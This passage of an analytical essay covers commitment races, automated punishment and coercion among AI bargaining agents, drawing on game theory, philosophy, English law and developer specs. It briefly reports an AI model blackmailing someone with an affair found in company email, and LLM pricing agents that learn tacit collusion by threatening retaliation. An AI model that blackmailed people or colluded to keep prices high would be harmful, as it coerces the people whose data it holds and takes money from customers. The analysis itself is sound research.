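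The games had 29 players, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so the players could neither start a spiral nor stop one. The main limitation is that people made every decision, so the games are little guide to punishments that nobody can call off. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand over all decisions in a crisis, which may be right. Even so, the players worried that the rival's automated warning system would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. Payne's simulated crises don't supply the missing evidence, because his suggestion that mutual credibility speeds up conflict rests on three games.

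### Demands that cannot both be met

Two commitments can also lead to disaster when both work as their designers intended. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already committed, so it gains by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

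The order of commitments in such a race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent adjusts to the commitments it has learned about, so it does best to make its own before learning about others'. The race therefore rewards agents for committing while they are still ignorant, which is when they are most likely to choose badly.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early on to punishing bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, their commitments lock them into war. Both solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two companies are dividing 100 hours on a shared machine, and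 the first can use at most 60 of them. Nash's rule gives them 50 hours each, and the other rule gives the first company 37.5 and the second 62.5. If each company's agent adopts the rule that favours it, they will ask for 112.5 hours between them, and each will regard the other's demand as bullying.

AIs can clash even when they have the same idea of fairness. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too.

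We can estimate how often this would happen under simple assumptions. Suppose two uncommitted AIs split 100 evenly, an AI that sees the other's commitment to demand 60 in time accepts the remaining 40, and both get nothing if both lock in. Compared with waiting, locking in gains an AI 10 if the other waits and loses it 40 if the other locks in, so it is worthwhile when the other's chance of locking in is below 20 per cent. If the AIs are alike and have no way to decide which should go first, each locks in one time in five, and they clash in 4 per cent of cases.

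Greedier commitments are more common, although they seem more provocative. If the demand is for 90, an AI that waits may be left with only 10, so it has little to lose by locking in as well. Each AI then locks in four times in five, and they clash in 64 per cent of cases.

### Models of failed bargaining

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mainly to explain strikes and wars. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) sets out a slightly simplified version. In Dutta's version, two sides dividing a prize announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the prize, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. With probability *q* it would lose more than the whole prize, so it is stuck, and otherwise it would lose nothing. Both sides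 are stuck with probability *q*², in which case they get nothing.

Each side takes this risk because it hopes to be stuck with its demand when the other isn't. Dutta proves that, for any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the sides make incompatible demands and fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. A low *q* makes a clash less likely, but it also makes an aggressive demand safer to try.

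In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each side can try to commit to a demand, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, however large the demand. Both sides therefore demand everything, and conflict follows whenever both commitments succeed. The payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the prize is 100, each attempt succeeds half the time, and the sides split the prize evenly if neither is committed. A side that tries to commit gets 75 on average instead of 50 if its opponent doesn't try, and 37.5 instead of 25 if its opponent does. Both therefore try, they fail to agree a quarter of the time, and each gets an average of 37.5 when it could have had 50.

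A perfectly reliable commitment device would change this. If an agent knew its opponent could not back down, it would gain nothing by committing too, so the side that committed first could take everything without a fight. The danger would then come from both sides committing at the same moment, as in the 60 per cent example.

Dutta found that conflict becomes much rarer if backing down can also bring a moderate loss, and if both sides can see these losses fairly accurately before deciding whether to concede. A greedy demand then leaves the opponent with so little that they would rather accept the loss from standing firm, so each side does better with the smaller demand. The two sides always agree if they face the same uncertain loss from backing down, or if their losses are independent and high losses are likely enough.

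One of his examples is the dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew whom the public would support until rallies and opinion polls showed that Hazare would lose a huge following if he retreated and that the government had less to lose. The government then backed down. Machines may not be able to avoid a conflict this way. An automatic lock either has a password or doesn't, which is close to Crawford's all-or-nothing case, and the seller can't find out which from anything like an opinion poll.

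People given a perfect commitment device behave better than most of these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs play an ultimatum game over 12 euros. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both players could first commit simultaneously and irrevocably to a minimum share. In theory the responder should have demanded 10 euros, but both players committed to about half. In the later rounds almost no money was wasted, whereas pairs who couldn't commit at all continued to have costly rejections.

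An equal split of 12 euros is an obvious agreement, and the players had several rounds to learn. The 100 machine hours have no obvious division. The experiment therefore shows that a shared standard can help control a commitment race, but it doesn't show that agents will have one.

### Can agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even capable AI systems that foresee the danger have an incentive to commit early, because an agent that stops to think may find that another has already committed. The 60 per cent example supports him, since both AIs understand the situation perfectly and still clash in 4 per cent of cases. Foresight could help earlier on, if the AIs or their developers agreed not to commit until they could verify each other's choices.

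Damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might be more common among AIs. Changing code is easier than making a lifelong vow, other parties may find the resulting commitment more credible, and a powerful AI may care less about its reputation. He presents the argument tentatively and isn't certain the problem is big.

An AI might instead commit conditionally, demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, because the other AI could exploit the condition by making a high demand itself. Suppose a conditional AI falls back to 40 when it meets an unconditional demand for 60, and two conditional AIs settle for 50 each. These payoffs are the same as for the AI that waited, so a conditional commitment protects the AI that makes it from disaster but doesn't deter either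 AI from racing to lock in a demand. Each is still tempted to lock in unconditionally one time in five, and the chance of a clash is still 4 per cent.

The incentive to commit early disappears only if doing so brings no gain. An AI could ensure this by refusing to accept less than half from anyone who locked in a demand for more. It doesn't have to refuse every time. If the other AI locks in 60 and the first AI accepts the remaining 40 slightly less than five times in six, the other AI gets slightly less than 50 on average and would have done better not to lock in. Refusing only some of the time also makes disagreements about fairness less damaging. The company that thinks 50 machine hours is fair would refuse a demand for 62.5 only slightly more than one time in five, so the two agents would usually reach a deal.

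But this policy deters only agents that learn of it before they commit. If the other agent has already locked in a demand for 60, an agent that refuses just loses the remaining 40. The policy is also a commitment, so an agent has to adopt it early, and one with an odd idea of fairness could do a lot of damage with it. Still, it is the only one of the three replies that changes what agents gain by racing to commit.

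There is also less to gain from the race if the others can reach a deal without the stubborn party. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some threshold. If a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if the group is small and the declarations are likely to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient. A buyer with three possible suppliers is in less danger from a supplier's locked-in demand than a buyer with one.

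### When automatic punishment steadies a relationship

Automatic suspension can work well in the supplier contract if both companies would recognise a violation from the same record. A scanner can show whether a truck came through the gate by six o'clock, provided the contract says whose clock to use. But whether the parts were of "acceptable quality" is a matter of judgment, and two agents that judge it separately will each find reasons to punish the other.

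The detector has to be accurate, but avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every late delivery. The seller stays punctual if lateness raises its chance of suspension by more than 40 percentage points. With a detector that misses a third of late deliveries and wrongly flags one punctual delivery in fifty, lateness raises that chance by about 65 points, and the pair loses only 0.24 a month on average to false alarms. Missed violations do no harm as long as the threat still deters the seller, but the pair loses 12 with every false alarm.

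Both agents also need to follow the same rule about what happens next. If the contract provides for the suspension, and the seller's agent can recognise it as a penalty rather than a new offence, that agent has no reason to retaliate. The pair then loses 12 once from a false alarm instead of starting a series of reprisals.

Finally, each side should know how the other will respond before it commits itself. If the second AI in the 60 per cent example could see the first one's commitment in time, it would take 40 per cent, which is unfair but better than nothing. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a later model in which bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, while others may hold out for some time. A seller that reads the buyer's suspension rule before signing can price the risk of false alarms into the contract or find another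 buyer.

A routine supply contract can meet all these conditions, but two nuclear powers in a crisis would struggle to meet any of them. Their warning systems have to interpret ambiguous signals, they seldom agree on who broke which rule, and neither can easily show the other what its machines will do.

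## When does a committed punishment become coercion?

Even if a lock never misfires, a buyer can use it to take money it has no right to. If the buyer's agent demands a discount on parts whose price the two companies have already agreed, and the seller can see that the lock will cut it off for refusing, the lock's reliability makes the demand harder to resist. Most people would call this coercion, but they would hesitate to say the same of a buyer that uses the same punishment, suspending orders, against a supplier that keeps delivering late. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference by asking which baseline to use when judging whether the threat would make the target worse off.

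### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick opened the modern debate in 1969 with his essay "Coercion". On his account, roughly, one party coerces another if it threatens to penalize an action in order to prevent it, and succeeds at least partly because the other wants to avoid the penalty. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* emphasizes that the target must comply. If the target defies the threat, the coercion was only attempted. A buyer that suspends the order after a late delivery is therefore not coercing that seller, though the suspension may be wrong for other reasons and may help coerce other sellers who are watching.

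Threats can coerce in a way that ordinary offers don't, so the account needs a way to tell them apart. A robber proposes to leave you worse off if you refuse, while an employer proposes to leave you better off if you accept. "Worse off" and "better off" are relative to a *baseline*, the situation we compare the proposal with. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what would probably have happened or what morally ought to have happened. In one of his examples, a man who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is that the slave isn't beaten, as morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the target would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is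 a threat.

AI agents make the predicted baseline easy to manipulate, because developers choose an agent's default behaviour. A buyer could program its agent to cancel every supplier's next order at the end of each month, then reinstate the order for any supplier that gives a discount. Reinstating the order would look like a favour, because the agent would otherwise have left it cancelled.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which draws heavily on court decisions, instead compares a proposal with what the target has a right to. On this view, a proposal is coercive if it would wrongfully leave the target with less than that and the target has no reasonable alternative to giving in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that several baselines were useful, depending on the issue. A court deciding whether to enforce the discount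 might need a different baseline from a manager deciding whether to blame the seller's agent for conceding it. A moral baseline can't settle whether a proposal is coercive until people agree on who owes what to whom. If a buyer and seller disagree about whether the contract allows a suspension, they will also disagree about whether threatening one is coercive.

*Coercion* (2026), a set of notes for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's alternative. Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is how the target would fare without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods from him, so he isn't threatening them by raising his prices.

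### Three agents

These baselines lead to different answers for different kinds of agent. Suppose a contract agent ends a supply contract after a late delivery, as the contract allows. A bargaining agent is dividing the 100 that two companies would earn from a new joint project, and will abandon the project unless its principal gets 60. A blackmailing agent has discovered that a seller's sales director was once bankrupt, and will publish this unless the seller lowers its prices.

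| Agent | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what the target is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | Worse, if the buyer would have let the delay go | No worse, because the contract allows it |
| Bargaining agent | Worse, if the companies would have split the 100 evenly | No worse, because neither company owes the other a deal |
| Blackmailing agent | Worse, because the secret would have stayed secret | Worse only if the director has a right to secrecy |

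On the predicted baseline, all three agents are making threats. Their targets all prefer that baseline, so Nozick's rule gives the same result. This isn't absurd, because coercion can be justified. Most people think a state is justified in coercing drunk drivers with the threat of a fine, for example. But this classification doesn't help a designer distinguish the contract agent from the blackmailer.

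Under the entitlement baseline, the contract agent is not coercing anyone, provided the contract allows it to leave. If the buyer has committed to a year of orders and the contract provides only for a small deduction when a delivery is late, cancelling the orders takes away something the buyer still owes. Whether the bargaining agent is coercing the other company also depends on what the companies have already settled. Walking away from a new project is hard bargaining, even though both companies lose by it. But if the companies jointly own a machine and each has a right to 50 of its 100 hours, an agent that keeps the machine idle until it gets 60 hours is withholding time that belongs to the other company.

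The demand for a discount of 3 is harder to classify. If the buyer hasn't promised to place the next order, withholding it would leave the seller no worse off than it was entitled to be. The threat therefore passes the entitlement test, even though the buyer is demanding to keep money it has already agreed to pay. To catch this case, a designer also has to ask whether the agent has any claim to what it is demanding.

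Blackmail raises the same difficulty. Publishing a true fact is usually lawful, and so is asking for a lower price, but threatening to publish the fact in order to get the lower price is a crime in many countries. If the director has no right to secrecy, the entitlement baseline gives no reason to object to the threat. Frankfurt's baseline does better here, because without the agent nobody would have published the bankruptcy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick similarly pointed out that someone who buys a blackmailer's silence ends up no better off than if the blackmailer had had nothing to do with them. Frankfurt's baseline fails in other cases, though. If the buyer threatened to break a firm promise to place the next order, the baseline would not count this as a threat, because without the buyer the seller would have no orders from it anyway.

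An AI agent will often learn secrets from files that somebody let it read for work. In Anthropic's blackmail simulations, for example, the model found out about the affair from company email. People whose messages pass through an agent usually have a right to confidentiality, so the threat counts as coercion under the entitlement baseline.

All of these tests look at how the proposal changes the target's situation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces this focus to Nozick's essay and argues that the coercer matters too. An agent that demands a discount from a thousand suppliers may put no more pressure on each than an agent that demands one from a single supplier, but its principal can impose terms on a whole market. A designer who checks each negotiation separately would miss this difference.

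### Deterrence as a rule of thumb

A simpler rule would let agents deter but never compel. This rule is often right, because a deterrent threat usually leaves targets with what they have, and people are usually entitled to what they have. But it is wrong when the threat is meant to prevent something the target has a right to do, or to extract something the target has no right to keep.

| | The target has no right to refuse | The target has a right to refuse |
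|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Deliver late and you lose the next order | Report our safety failures and you lose the next order |
| Compellence | Pay last month's invoice by Friday or we stop deliveries | Cut the agreed price by Friday or you lose the next order |

The rule would let an agent silence a supplier who wanted to report a danger, and would stop a supplier's agent from pressing for payment of an overdue bill.

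An agent can also turn compellence into deterrence by acting first. If it books 60 of the 100 shared machine hours and then threatens to retaliate against anybody who cancels a booking, it is defending the status quo. Schelling's distinction works best when both sides have lived with an arrangement long enough to accept it, but programs can act in seconds, so the arrangement one of them defends may be as new as the dispute.

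### Giving one's word

Even if the buyer's threat to suspend late suppliers was legitimate, making the threat doesn't oblige the buyer to suspend the order after a late delivery, because a threat doesn't bind the way a promise does. If the buyer promises a bonus for punctual delivery and then keeps the money, it wrongs the seller, who has a claim to the bonus and can insist on it or waive it. The seller has no such claim to a suspension, so the buyer doesn't wrong the seller by relenting. Even if a threat did create a claim, the seller would simply waive it. In 1969, the philosopher John Searle described a promise as a pledge to do something *for* someone and a threat as a pledge to do something *to* them.

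A buyer that threatens to suspend an order if delivery is late also assures the seller that the order is safe if delivery is on time. The seller may spend money on extra drivers because of that assurance. If the buyer then suspends the order despite punctual delivery, it has broken its word to somebody who relied on it. A designer therefore has much more reason to stop an agent from punishing compliance than to stop it from showing mercy.

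Other people may also have a claim. If the buyer told all its suppliers that it would enforce the same deadline against everyone, some may have bought extra trucks as a result, and they could fairly object if it then excused a competitor. The players in Rennes who paid to punish empty threats may have felt something similar, since those threats had encouraged them to contribute. But the buyer owes the other suppliers only equal treatment, which it could also provide by relaxing the deadline for everyone and compensating those who had bought trucks.

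A bluff is a lie about the speaker's intentions, but human negotiators tolerate a lot of bluffing. The American Bar Association's rules of conduct forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a lawyer's statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, does not count drawing a weapon merely to frighten someone as deadly force, so people may sometimes threaten what they would have no right to do.

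An AI agent trained not to lie has less freedom to bluff, but that training gives it little reason to carry out a threat it made sincerely. A buyer that meant to suspend the order, and relents on learning that another driver hit the seller's truck, has changed its mind without having lied. Honesty does count against relenting habitually, because an agent that has excused its last fifty late suppliers cannot truthfully tell the next one to expect a suspension. It could instead state how often it suspends late suppliers. If the buyer suspends half of them, it can honestly say so, and that is enough to deter a seller whom a 40 per cent chance of suspension would deter.

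### Quinn's punishing machine

A buyer's earlier commitment may give it little reason to punish, but the buyer could still have a right to. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, derived such a right from the right to protect oneself. Quinn argued that we may punish wrongdoers because we may threaten them with punishment, reversing the usual assumption that we may threaten them because we may punish them.

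Quinn starts from the claim that people may put spikes on a wall to keep out burglars, and that a burglar who climbs it knowing about the spikes has no complaint if they injure him. Now suppose the only protection available is a machine that acts too late to stop the crime, but reliably identifies the wrongdoer afterwards and imposes a penalty that nobody can call off. Switching it on is still self-protection, because fewer people will commit crimes if they know about it. If people have a right to switch it on, the penalty doesn't violate the wrongdoer's rights. Finally, suppose people impose the same penalty for the same crime without the machine. The wrongdoer suffers nothing that the machine wouldn't have inflicted, so Quinn concludes that punishing him doesn't violate his rights either.

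The buyer's automatic lock is a modest version of Quinn's imaginary machine. If the buyer had a right to set the lock before the delivery date, then on Quinn's argument an agent may also decide for itself to suspend a late supplier. But this permission doesn't give the agent a reason to do it. Suspending the order still costs the buyer 2, and may achieve nothing if nobody else will ever know about it.

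One objection is that a person, unlike the machine, can stop. An agent that can still relent after a late delivery needs a separate justification for suspending the order, much as Lewis argued about nuclear retaliation. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 2022) examines a real practice with this structure, in which an officer threatens to shoot a fleeing suspect. Killing a suspect merely to stop him running away is excessive, since the law presumes him innocent. Yet Finkelstein thinks that the officer may legitimately make the threat, and that in at least some cases it seems acceptable to follow through. The United States Supreme Court accepts only a narrower version. Even after a warning, an officer may not shoot a fleeing suspect without probable cause to believe that he poses a risk of harm to others.

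Quinn argues from what a machine may do to what people may do, but courts have also reasoned in the opposite direction. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when anybody opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The court reasoned that the owners could not set a trap to shoot him because they could not have shot him in person for this. Quinn and the court both treat people and machines alike, so we cannot use that likeness to determine which punishments are permissible. We need a separate reason to think that the buyer may set its lock, such as the seller's agreement to the contract.

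A related theory holds that punishment is a form of self-defence. David Boonin objects that it would justify punishing innocent people and punishing disproportionately, that it can't make sense of excuses, and that it doesn't justify harming offenders intentionally. Cogley, in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, replies that a suitable version of the theory avoids all four problems. The objections about innocence and excuses are the most pressing for automatic punishment, because a lock that relies only on a gate scanner treats careless and unlucky suppliers the same way. Quinn's argument doesn't help with false alarms either, since it covers only people who did what the threat warned against. Yet once a threat works well, a buyer can keep it credible only by punishing sellers the buyer believes are innocent. To defend those suspensions, the buyer would have to show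 that the sellers had knowingly accepted the risk of errors.

Finally, punishing somebody to influence others may treat that person as a mere means. Quinn thought so, and denied that self-protection justifies punishing an aggressor solely to deter other people. *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (Otsuka, 1996) argues that a right of self-protection can justify such punishment. This dispute matters for the buyer with a thousand contracts, because it suspends late suppliers only to keep others punctual. On Quinn's view, the buyer should instead justify each suspension by the warning that the late supplier received and ignored.

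### Duress, blackmail and penalty clauses

English courts refuse to enforce an agreement that one side obtained by illegitimate pressure, which lawyers call duress. In a 1989 case, Atlas Express had agreed to deliver baskets for a small importer at a fixed price per carton, then found it had overestimated the size of the loads. It refused to carry any more unless the importer agreed to pay a higher minimum. The importer had a large order to fill for Woolworths and couldn't find another carrier in time, so it signed. The court held that the importer didn't have to pay the extra. This decision fits both parts of Wertheimer's account, because Atlas threatened to break a contract and the importer had no reasonable alternative.

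Courts are more reluctant to intervene when the threatened act is lawful. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a travel agent whose business depended on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. The airline gave notice that it would end their contract, as it was entitled to do, and the agent agreed to drop its claims for unpaid commission in return for a new contract. The court accepted that threatening a lawful act can amount to duress in rare cases, but found no duress here because the airline genuinely believed it didn't owe the commission. A buyer that gets a discount by threatening not to place an order it never promised would therefore usually be allowed to keep the discount.

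Under England's Theft Act 1968, a demand backed by menaces is blackmail unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. An agent demanding payment of a real debt might have reasonable grounds, but threatening to reveal a director's bankruptcy would still be an improper way to reinforce the demand. The crime is complete once somebody makes the demand, whether or not they would have carried out the threat. The statute is awkward to apply to AI agents because it depends on what a person believes, and the principal may not know that the agent has demanded anything.

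The law also limits punishments that both sides agreed to in advance. English courts used to ask whether the sum payable for breaking a contract was a genuine estimate of the other side's loss. The UK Supreme Court replaced this approach in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), calling both the idea of a genuine estimate and the concept of deterrence "unhelpful" in its summary of the decision. A clause is now unenforceable if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in getting the contract performed. Lord Mance asked first what legitimate business interest the clause protects, and then whether the clause is extravagant, exorbitant or unconscionable.

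The court applied this test to two punishments and upheld both. Talal El Makdessi had sold control of a large Middle Eastern advertising group and then broken a promise not to compete with it, so under the contract he lost the last two instalments of the price. Barry Beavis had overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour and was charged £85. The car park's operator lost almost nothing when Beavis overstayed, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers.

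According to Estates Gazette's summary of the judgment, a clause can deter without being an unlawful penalty, but the innocent party has no proper interest in simply punishing the defaulter. If a buyer charges 10 for a late delivery that costs it 5, a court might uphold the charge if late parts put the rest of the buyer's production schedule at risk. A charge of 1,000 would be hard to defend, however well it deterred lateness. The test covers only what a contract imposes for a breach, so it doesn't restrict a buyer that decides not to place an order it never promised to place.

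Agreeing to a punishment also changes what the target is entitled to. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) quotes the judges' "strong initial presumption" that properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. A buyer can't rely on this presumption against a small supplier that accepted its AI negotiator's standard terms without a lawyer. However, Beavis also had no lawyer when he parked, and he still had to pay.

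### What developers allow

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 to set out how Claude should behave, lists threats among the ways Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, even if the business deploying it wants it to. When Claude negotiates for a buyer, the seller isn't a user, but Claude should still be honest and considerate towards the seller without representing the seller's interests. This makes it hard for Claude to bluff on the buyer's behalf, but seems to allow a sincere warning that the buyer will use its rights under a contract.

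OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addressed punishment more directly by barring models from adopting goals beyond their instructions, such as acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality." An agent following this rule could suspend a late supplier because its principal had chosen that policy, but not because it thought the supplier deserved to suffer. Agents also had to work within an agreed scope, including a time limit, keep their actions proportionate to the task, and prefer easily reversible steps. These rules make it hard for a model to commit irrevocably to a punishment.

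OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar overall. However, users can now explicitly override the rule on side effects, which no customer could override before. A buyer therefore seems freer to tell its agent to impose a punishment that is hard to undo, though this may change little in practice. Under the new version, the model should also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should not get around restrictions by delegating, so a model that may not impose a punishment itself shouldn't set up a smart contract to impose it.

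A seller who knows these rules has some reason to doubt a threat that depends on the model alone, since the model is supposed to let people overrule it. But the rules are an imperfect guide to how models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always follow the constitution, which covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. OpenAI made a similar admission in 2025 about its models at the time.

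### Punishments that customers pay for

A punishment can leave both the punisher and the target better off and still harm others. Suppose two companies make the same part at a cost of 6, and customers buy 100 a month at any price up to 10. If both companies charge 10, each sells 50 parts and earns 200. One of them could take every sale and earn 300 by cutting its price to 9. But if the other responds with a price war that holds the price at 7 for the next month, each earns only 50 that month. The company that cut its price then earns 350 over the two months instead of 400, so it does better to keep its price at 10. If ordinary competition would have kept the price at 7, the two companies together earn an extra 300 a month because of the threat, all of it paid by their customers.

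Neither company is coercing the other in Wertheimer's sense, because neither has a right to be spared competition. The customers are harmed although nobody has threatened them, so tests of coercion that cover only the threatener and the target leave out this harm. Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can sustain almost any rule applies here too, since it doesn't depend on the rule benefiting anyone outside the arrangement.

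Pricing programs can learn to behave like this without being told to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

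*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language model agents. These agents write down their plans, so the researchers could check whether the plans expressed concern about starting a price war. They showed by experiment that plans expressing this concern led to higher prices. The agents behaved as if they would punish price cuts and expected their opponents to do the same. The models in the public goods experiments rarely spent anything to punish other players, but prices can stay high even if punishment is rare, as long as each agent expects the other to retaliate.

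Some economists doubt that punishment explains the high prices. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argue that simple learning programs may get stuck at high prices by mistake, because they haven't experimented enough to learn that cutting prices would be more profitable. If so, better programs might compete harder. This explanation is less plausible for language models that write about price wars in their plans, although a model's written plan doesn't always show why it acts as it does.

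*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the theory of such punishments back through several decades of work on cartels, including a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. In that model, firms can't see whether a rival has secretly undercut them, so they have to guess from market conditions. A fall in demand can start a price war even if nobody has cheated. These false alarms cost the firms money, but their customers get lower prices until the war ends. Accurate records and clear rules would make a supply contract safer, but they would also help a cartel avoid price wars and keep its prices high.

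Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits companies from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally allows a company to observe its rivals and adapt to them. If pricing agents learn to avoid retaliation without exchanging messages, they may cost customers as much as a cartel would, yet a prosecutor may have no agreement to prove.

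## How large, how certain and how revocable should a punishment be?

A buyer entitled to punish late deliveries still has to decide how severe the punishment should be, how reliably it should follow a violation, and who can call it off. In the supplier example, a suspension costs the seller 10 because losing an order costs that much, and nobody chose that figure to fit the 4 the seller gains by delivering late.

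### The smallest penalty that deters

Economists who study law enforcement have a formula for this. Let *h* be the chance that the buyer punishes a late delivery, *a* the chance that it punishes a punctual one, *F* the penalty and *g* the seller's gain from being late. A late seller gets *g* − *hF* on average, and a punctual one gets −*aF*. Being late therefore doesn't pay if

(*h* − *a*)*F* > *g*, or equivalently *F* > *g*/(*h* − *a*).

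Suppose the buyer's system catches 95 per cent of late deliveries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of punctual ones. The penalty then has to exceed 4/0.9, or about 4.4, so a penalty of 10 is more than twice what is needed. The encyclopedia article *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because missed violations make it safer to break the rule and false alarms reduce the benefit of obeying it.

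Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this on students in Milan, who could steal 10 euros from another participant at the risk of a 10-euro fine. When every thief and no honest player was fined, 29 per cent of the students stole, but 77 per cent stole when a quarter of thieves escaped and a quarter of honest players were fined. With those error rates, the formula requires a fine of more than 20 euros. But even without errors the fine only equalled the gain, so the experiment doesn't show how much errors matter when the fine is much larger than the gain.

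In a second study, 75 per cent stole when half of all thieves escaped, and 92 per cent stole when half of all honest players paid the fine. The formula treats these errors as equally harmful because it assumes people care only about averages. But a wrongful fine took an honest player's last 10 euros, while a thief who escaped ended up richer. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed the players' starting money to even out the stakes. A small supplier that can't afford to lose an order may likewise respond to false alarms more strongly than the formula predicts.

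Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that some errors threaten the guilty and the innocent alike. If the buyer's system sometimes penalizes this seller for another company's delay, the seller can't avoid that risk by being late itself. Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, replied that wrongful convictions do weaken deterrence in general. In the supplier example, the answer depends on whether penalties add up. If the seller can lose only one order a month, a mix-up can't add to the penalty when the seller is already losing that order for being late, but a punctual seller can still lose an order to one. Mix-ups then weaken the threat because they reduce what the seller gains by being on time.

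### Why not make it larger?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a large fine imposed rarely can deter as well as a small one imposed often, and costs less to enforce. The buyer could check one delivery in ten and multiply the penalty by ten. But a single false alarm might then bankrupt a small supplier, and a court might refuse to enforce the penalty.

A very large penalty also leaves little room to punish worse conduct more severely. Polinsky and Shavell use the term *marginal deterrence* for discouraging people from doing something worse once they have decided to break a rule. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. A seller that will lose the whole order for arriving an hour late has no reason to hurry once it is late, and may leave the parts in its warehouse until the following week. A penalty that starts just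 above 4.4 and grows with each day of delay gives the seller a reason to deliver as soon as it can.

It is also better for some deliveries to be late. Suppose that in a snowstorm the seller would save 8 by waiting a day, and the delay would cost the buyer 5. The two companies together do better if the truck waits. For such cases, Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of imposing it. After allowing for false alarms, this comes to 5/0.9, or about 5.6. The seller would then spend up to 5 to be on time, which is what punctuality is worth to the buyer, so it would wait. With a penalty of 10 it would spend up to 9, so it would send the truck despite the storm. The rule is for fines that one party pays to another, so it fits a discount better than a suspension, which destroys value.

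If the buyer can only suspend orders, it could suspend half an order. This would cost the seller 5 and the buyer 1, and each false alarm would cost the pair 6 instead of 12. The smaller penalty would still deter lateness, but only just, because the seller would do better to deliver late if the system caught fewer than 85 per cent of late deliveries. A buyer that is unsure how reliable its system is, or how much the seller gains from lateness, needs a penalty larger than the minimum.

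### Letting a person cancel the punishment

The formula also shows how many suspensions a manager could cancel before the threat stopped deterring lateness. Suppose a manager reviews each suspension before it takes effect and cancels a share *c* of them at random. Both chances of suspension fall in proportion, so being late now adds an average of 9(1 − *c*) to the seller's penalties. The seller still has reason to be punctual as long as this exceeds 4, which means *c* must be below five-ninths, or about 56 per cent.

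A reviewer who examines the evidence should do better than a coin. The table uses the original penalty of 10.

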